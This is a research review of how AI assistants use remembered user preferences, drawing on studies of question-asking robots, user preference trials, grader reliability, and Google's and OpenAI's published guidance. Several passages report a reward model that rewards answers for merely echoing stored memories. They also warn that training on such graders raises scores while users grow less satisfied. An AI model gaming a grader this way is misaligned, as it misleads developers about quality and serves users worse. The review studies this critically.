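Asking the user can settle doubts that stored notes and past choices cannot. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested how much asking helps, using a simulated household robot that makes breakfast. Each of 16 invented users has about 14 preferences, of which five or six apply to a given breakfast. Some are conditional, such as using the espresso machine if there is one and making pour-over coffee otherwise. The robot can ask open-ended questions at any point, and a language model answers for the user.

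Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. Their method, Reflection-DPO, works as follows:

1. An untrained "student" model makes breakfast without knowing the user's preferences.
2. At each step, a "teacher" model that does know them proposes an action, such as adding almonds to the cereal.
3. If the two disagree, the student suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's action, such as which toppings the user wants.
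4. The researchers calculate how much the question helps.
5. If it helps enough, the student learns to ask it. Otherwise, the student learns the teacher's action, unless that action was too improbable without information the student lacked.

The calculation in step 4 is

Δ_q = P(aᵗ | q, x) − P(aᵗ | x)

where aᵗ is the teacher's action, q is the question, x is everything that has happened so far, and P is the probability that the student assigns to the action. The training itself uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a better action relative to a worse one. The table shows results for users who weren't part of the training.

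| Robot | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, may ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained with Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Already knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Compared with the untrained robot, the trained one satisfied another 8.6% of preferences but asked about seven more questions. Asking before every action satisfied a further 7.9%, but took almost 13 more questions. Many of these were pointless, such as whether the stove was on medium heat, which the robot could have checked for itself. The training didn't penalize questions, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the trained robot asks more than it needs to.

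A student trained to imitate the teacher without learning to ask satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, which was worse than no training at all. The teacher already knew the preferences and never had to ask, so the student learned to act just as confidently without that knowledge. An assistant trained only on examples of perfect bookings could pick up the same habit.

Even with access to every preference, the robot failed to satisfy a third of them, for example by leaving the toast unbuttered. Asking more questions can't fix that kind of mistake. The robot's model, Llama 3.1 70B, is also old. But when Ning and colleagues had the newer phone agent plan its questions, it showed a similar trade-off between success and needless questions.

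Lee and colleagues' movie assistant follows written rules for choosing between asking and acting. It acts when the user has named an option or accepted a suggestion. It suggests an option when the user's preferences favor one, but waits for a yes before selecting it. It asks when several options remain and the user has said nothing that distinguishes them. The rules also forbid it to invent a tie-breaker, such as picking the cheapest option.

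Under these rules, the client's liking for the steakhouse could justify suggesting it but not booking it, which would give the client a chance to mention the guest. The drawback is that the assistant sent about 20 more messages per booking than the ordinary one, partly because it announced changes to the screen. The extra messages seem to have annoyed people most when they had to listen to them. Some participants wanted the assistant to do more on its own, such as checking which showtimes had three adjacent seats. Lee and colleagues suggest that an assistant should act without confirmation only when the user can easily undo the result.

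### Comparing the remedies on the client dinner

The table applies each method to the four reasons the steakhouse might be wrong. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, because none of the trials included such a dinner.

| Remedy | Liked it only for working lunches | Something matters more tonight | Taste has changed | Guest has unmentioned needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with scope | Yes, if the note names the occasion | Partly, if it records strength | Only if someone updates the note | No |
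| Notes grouped by subject | Rarely, since both meals share a subject | No | No | No |
| Training on context | Yes, if the model knows the situation | Yes | Only if the context reveals it | Perhaps, from general knowledge |
| Bayesian teaching | Not as tested | Yes, for features such as price | Slowly, from new choices | No |
| Dropping the least important wish | No | Yes | No | No |
| Asking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the client knows or can find out |

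Asking the user works in the widest range of cases, but only if the assistant can identify what to ask. Training on context might help it choose the right question, and a note stating the occasion could make some questions unnecessary.

The trials provide much less evidence about whether these methods would protect the client with the nut allergy. Only Hannoon and colleagues separately counted the memories that a model wrongly used and those it wrongly ignored. In the breakfast trial, violating a preference lowered the score by the same amount whether it concerned a food the user avoided or the order of pouring milk and cereal. Kurmaz gave wishes different weights but treated each as something the buyer could give up. An assistant could score well on either test and still book a restaurant where the client can't eat safely.

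## What users prefer and how deployed assistants behave

In most of these trials, researchers decided which preferences belonged in an answer, and the people who held those preferences might have decided differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked 87 people to judge answers to their own questions, including answers written with notes about their lives and answers written without them.

### Answers with and without memory

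Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account that produced a profile of them and a list of their recent questions. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each question, software retrieved nine of these memories, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered once with the memories and once without. The participant saw both answers side by side, unlabeled, and chose the one they would rather receive.

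The models worked under three instructions. The ordinary instruction was to use memories where relevant and appropriate. The conservative one allowed memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, and the aggressive one encouraged using personal context whenever possible.

| Instruction | Preferred the answer without memory | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
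| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

Only the aggressive instruction produced a clear result, with participants preferring the answers without memory. The other two gaps are about three points, which is very small given how unstable the choices were. When ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, they picked the same side 68% of the time. The participants also never compared a conservative answer with an aggressive one, because every pair had one answer with memory and one without.

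Whether people preferred answers with memory depended more on the model than on the instruction. Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%), but preferred answers without memory from Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%).

Claude's result is surprising because in PairPref the same model hardly ever left an unsuitable preference out of a written reply. The two studies probably differ mainly in how often a preference was unsuitable. PairPref pairs every preference with a situation where it shouldn't guide the answer, but such situations may be rare in people's ordinary questions. A model that uses memory too readily could therefore please most users most of the time and still apply a preference where it doesn't fit, such as by booking a steakhouse for a vegetarian.

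For each participant, the researchers kept only the 15 pairs in which memory made the biggest difference, so these percentages don't show how often memory helps across everything a person asks. Many of the other answers would presumably have been much the same with or without memory.

In two of the published cases, it is hard to tell what people were reacting to. In one, a participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The notes mentioned the Spider-Man trilogy with Tom Holland, so the model with memory could plan around three films, while the model without it had to ask what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memory.

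Another participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. According to the notes, they were most productive around noon, so the answer with memory put the main session between 12 and 2. The participant rated the answer without memory much better and didn't explain why. Noon may already have passed when they asked, or they may not have cared about noon and preferred the other answer because it was more thorough, with an evening rehearsal and some spare time the next morning.

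### Predicting which answer a user will choose

The researchers then tried to predict these choices. A language model read examples of what people had preferred and proposed features that might explain them, such as length or whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. In one run this produced 12 features. A simple statistical model then learned how much weight to give each:

p = σ(b + Σₖ wₖ · xₖ)

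Here p is the probability that the user prefers the answer with memory, xₖ is the score on feature k, wₖ is its weight and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights on some participants and tested them on others, using only the 291 pairs in which someone rated one answer "much better".

| Method of prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
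| Always choose the answer without memory | 55.0% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model, given the memories | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, with a list of criteria | 59.6% |
| Learned weights, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Learned weights, other features only | 67.0% |
| Learned weights, all features | 72.8% |

The full model's accuracy is close to 73.9%, the rate at which participants repeated their own strong choices, so there may be little left to predict. But the 55% baseline is weak. Going by the paper's breakdown, someone who knew which model wrote each pair could be right 64% of the time by choosing the answer without memory for Gemini and the answer with memory for the other two. The learned weights do better than this rule for all three models, though by only about four points for Gemini.

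People were more likely to prefer the answer with memory if it had more headings (0.65) or was longer (0.57). These were the two largest weights, and neither is about memory. The next largest were for how relevant the memories were to the question (0.39) and whether the evidence justified the assumptions about the user (0.32). A developer who trained an assistant to maximize this score might get longer answers with more headings before getting an assistant that leaves out irrelevant memories.

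### Which facts people consider relevant

A personalized answer can disappoint because the model's note about the user is false, because it is irrelevant, or because it is relevant but the model uses it badly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined these causes separately, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

Researchers had a language model write notes on each user's background and preferences from their conversations, then asked people whether the conversations supported the notes. People found problems with an additional 22% of the notes from real conversations, compared with notes from the invented conversations in CUPID, PrefEval and a third dataset. In just over half of the doubtful notes, the model generalized from too little evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French".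 In another 16%, it mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as inferring a career in marketing from a fictional cover letter.

Noting that a user "loves steak" on the basis of three lunches would be the same kind of error as the French lessons. Tests with generated histories therefore probably make the first step look easier than it is. Such errors seem fixable. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to flag unsupported notes and sent those back for revision, which raised the share of notes that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%.

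Three people and five models judged whether each of 3,969 facts should affect the answer to a particular request. Each person judged about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models judged between 40% and 60% relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority of people more often than the other models did, at 72%, but calling every fact irrelevant would have matched it about 80% of the time.

Training on the human judgments made a small model, Qwen3-4B, much more selective. People agreed with 61% of the facts it marked as relevant, up from 27%. But it found only 67% of the facts that people considered relevant, down from 94%. The added selectivity isn't worth it if the model misses a fact such as a nut allergy.

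The judges in this study didn't know the users, and the requests weren't the users' own. A stranger can tell that an allergy matters when planning a dinner, but not whether a particular user enjoys having their hobbies brought into an explanation. The gap between 20% and 40–60% is probably too wide to be just a matter of taste, though its exact size would depend on who the judges were.

Finally, when the models wrote answers using only the facts that people had marked as relevant, people still rated 54.6% of the answers no better than a generic one. The comparable figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, under the ordinary instruction, is 61.3%. Irrelevant facts can't explain the 54.6%, because people had already removed them. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly better than generic ones on average, while personalization made answers from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

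### Whether model graders agree with people

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model grade the answers. These models choose personalized answers more often than people do. On the 291 clear choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users preferred the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time and the Skywork reward model 81.1%. When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input and left the answers unchanged, it chose the same answers only 19.6% of the time. Skywork was apparently rewarding answers for matching the memories, whether or not that helped.

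Zhang and colleagues found that their model graders also gave higher ratings than people did. Some open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". People rated these answers only 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Models that often wrote such phrases also tended to give higher ratings to answers containing them, although five models are too few to establish a general rule.

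In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested graders on planted errors. They generated 403 scenarios, each with a long conversation history, one good answer and one answer with a single deliberate error. In one scenario, a user who had insisted on online-only events later prefers hybrid ones, and the faulty answer might ignore the change or keep following the old rule. The grader sees one answer at a time and judges whether it uses the history properly, too little or too much. Two people did the same task for 100 of the scenarios.

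| Grader | Under-personalization recognized | Over-personalization recognized | Good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of two | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

The models were much worse than people at noticing when an answer had neglected a preference. Across the full set, they labeled 26.6% of these answers as using *too much* of the history. This mistake is dangerous because it can lead developers to the wrong fix. If an assistant overlooked the client's nut allergy and the grader labeled the answer over-personalized, the obvious fix would be to use memory less, which would make the assistant overlook allergies more often.

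The two human judges were surprisingly bad at spotting over-personalization, recognizing 62.5% and 50.0% of the cases. Kimi K2.5 recognized more than either of them, but it also flagged about a quarter of the good answers, so it may just have flagged answers more readily. Perhaps readers don't notice when an answer uses a preference unnecessarily, or notice and don't mind. Some of the planted errors may also be debatable, since the two judges' agreed answers about how much influence each preference should have matched the researchers' 86.3% of the time. But that disagreement is probably too small to explain why they missed almost half of the errors.

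The four models used as graders were evidently better at spotting an invented preference than at judging how much a real one should count. They recognized between 63% and 91% of the cases in which an answer assumed something the user had never said. When a preference did apply but dominated an answer it should only have influenced, they recognized between 11% and 43% of cases, even though Liu and colleagues accepted either error label as correct.

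Pointing out the relevant parts of the conversation barely helped graders identify the good answer. They picked it 89.0% of the time when they saw both answers at once. When they scored the answers separately, the good one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties.

### What unreliable graders do to a test

A grader's errors can raise or lower an assistant's reported failure rate. If f is the true share of over-personalized replies, r is the share of those that the grader catches and a is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, then

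reported rate = r · f + a · (1 − f)

Suppose an assistant over-personalizes 30% of its replies and the rest are good. If every false alarm counts as a report of over-personalization, the measured share for this same assistant would be 24% with GLM-5's rates from the table and 39% with Kimi K2.5's.

Comparisons between assistants are safer. If the grader makes the same kinds of errors on both, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by r − a, which is about 0.5 for either grader, so the better assistant still scores higher. This fails if the grader favors one assistant's style, as would the open models that favored responses that mentioned a user's interests.

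Graders' reliability also depends on what researchers ask them to judge. They can judge how far a reply relies on a preference mostly from what the reply contains, but deciding whether it suits the situation requires the kind of judgment that graders got wrong in Liu and colleagues' test. PairPref's selectivity score depends only on reliance, so it is probably more trustworthy than the pair success rate, which also depends on suitability. Multiple-choice tests don't need a grader, although somebody still has to decide which choice is right.

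Using several models as graders isn't much of a safeguard, since they may agree only because they share a bias. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement about relevance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people, and only 0.30 between models and people.

The consequences are worse if a developer uses the grader for training. If the grader favors personalization, the assistant will learn to personalize more, and its scores will rise while its users become less satisfied.

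### Google's Personal Intelligence

When Google launched Personal Intelligence as a beta for paying US subscribers in January 2026, it warned of "over-personalization", in which Gemini connects unrelated topics. In Google's example, Gemini might infer from photos taken at a golf course that a parent likes golf, when the parent is there only for their son's sake. Google suggests telling Gemini, "I don't like golf."

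That correction would stop Gemini from recommending golf clubs, but it leaves out the reason for the photos. The same parent might want a hotel near a golf course for a family holiday, and a note that they dislike golf would make Gemini less likely to suggest one. "I go for my son" would be a better correction, though few people would think to say that.

Venkatachary's report gives further examples of "tunnel vision". After seeing an email about the user's job, Gemini might answer every question as if for a software engineer. Or a user with a marathon coming up might ask which socks to buy and hear only about running socks. The second case is harder, because the marathon could well be why the user asked. The mistake is to recommend only running socks, when Gemini could recommend a running pair and an everyday pair.

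Avoiding connections between distant topics wouldn't solve this. In Google's own success story, an executive was shopping for minivan tires, and Gemini suggested an all-weather option after finding family road trips in his photos. Holiday photos and tires seem no more closely related than a marathon and socks, but the road trips are useful because they show how the family uses the van.

Some errors come from the records an assistant uses. According to Venkatachary, Gemini often assumes that a transaction in an email took place, so it might recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. Likewise, one of three steakhouse confirmations could be for a lunch that the client cancelled. Gemini may also attribute one person's tastes to another when they share a household account.

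The planned fixes are general: internal testing, adjustments to the model, user feedback, and research on retrieval and on using long contexts. Venkatachary doesn't describe a method for deciding whether a preference applies. For now, Gemini relies largely on users to correct it in the chat or rate a bad answer "thumbs down". Gemini also tries to explain which personal information it used, which would help a client notice that a recommendation was based on old lunches.

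Users can also have Gemini regenerate an answer without personalization. They can then compare the two versions, which made the task much easier for model graders. But users will only ask for the second version if they suspect a problem, and it leaves out everything personal, which in the client's case would include both the steakhouse and the nut allergy.

Under Google's rule on sensitive information, Gemini aims not to make "proactive assumptions" about matters such as health, though it will discuss them if asked. This makes sense for a user whose email contains a receipt from a clinic. But the rule would be harmful if it also led Gemini to ignore a known allergy in a restaurant search because the user hadn't mentioned it again. It needn't have that effect, since an allergy the user has stated isn't an assumption, but Google doesn't address the case.

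### Written rules about a user's intent

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should interpret what people want. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

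In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old. In his summary of the guidance, a model should adapt to what it knows about the user without generalizing too far, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. This is the right advice for the client dinner, because the remark about lunch shouldn't apply to dinner and the vegetarian guest is a detail of the request. But the advice gives a model no way to recognize that it has generalized too far, which is where models go wrong. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

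OpenAI also writes in the Spec that following instructions only literally wastes a model's abilities, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should consider how the user might respond if they noticed overlooked consequences or had more time to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say that they may regret it, but it should not treat this prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

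This is close to the deferential view of an assistant's authority, with a duty to speak up. An assistant that is almost sure the client would waive the deposit rule should therefore still ask. The Spec also gives the guest some protection, because one of its five values is care, which Newsroom America describes as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected and to relevant social norms. An assistant following the Spec would have its own reason to consider what the vegetarian can eat.

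A remembered taste also has less authority than an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz explains that users can override some principles in OpenAI's Model Spec only explicitly, while its "guidelines" are weaker defaults that context can override. In the earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed that personalization in products such as ChatGPT would never override anything above the level of a guideline.

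KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules about style so that models would follow users' preferences more closely. That change makes the failures in BenchPreS, such as jokes in formal letters, more relevant. The new principle about social norms should help prevent them if models apply it.

OpenAI and Google differ on whether an assistant should show that it is using memory. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's Spec favors using remembered information silently or naturally where possible, while Gemini tries to point to its sources. People in Zhang and colleagues' study rated answers about the same either way, so an assistant could probably show its reasons without annoying users much. The case for showing them is stronger for a booking, because an explanation like "I chose this because you like steak", though clumsy,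 gives the client a chance to object.

Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. If a rule tells a model not to override the details of a user's request, outsiders can check case by case whether the model followed it. A model with good judgment might do better when booking a dinner that no rule anticipated, but it is harder to say in advance what it should book.

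Neither document is evidence of how the products behave. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes. PairPref's results for GPT-6 Astra date from the month before the revision, so they can't show whether the new guidance on memory has made a difference.

### Measuring errors in live use

Google's two documents list what can go wrong with Personal Intelligence, but not how often it does. A user deciding whether to connect their email would need to know whether tunnel vision harms one answer in ten or one in ten thousand.

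Counting complaints wouldn't show whether assistants use memory too much or too little, because users can miss both kinds of error. A traveler can see that an itinerary has too many coffee shops, but a client who gets a reasonable restaurant recommendation can't tell that an old note kept a better one off the list. Under-personalization is just as easy to miss, because users may not remember telling the assistant what it failed to use. A thumbs-down also doesn't show which kind of error occurred, or whether memory was involved.

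A company could get a better estimate by randomly sampling requests from consenting users, answering each with and without memory, and asking which answer the user prefers and why. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* already does most of this. The company would mainly need to drop that paper's screening for large differences, so that the results reflect ordinary use. It would also have to report wrongly used and wrongly ignored memories separately, and count a missed allergy as more serious than an unwanted mention of coffee.

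The participants judged answers as they read them, before acting on any. A study of assistants that make bookings would also have to ask participants again afterward. A client might be pleased to see a favorite steakhouse suggested, then change their mind when their guest opens the menu.
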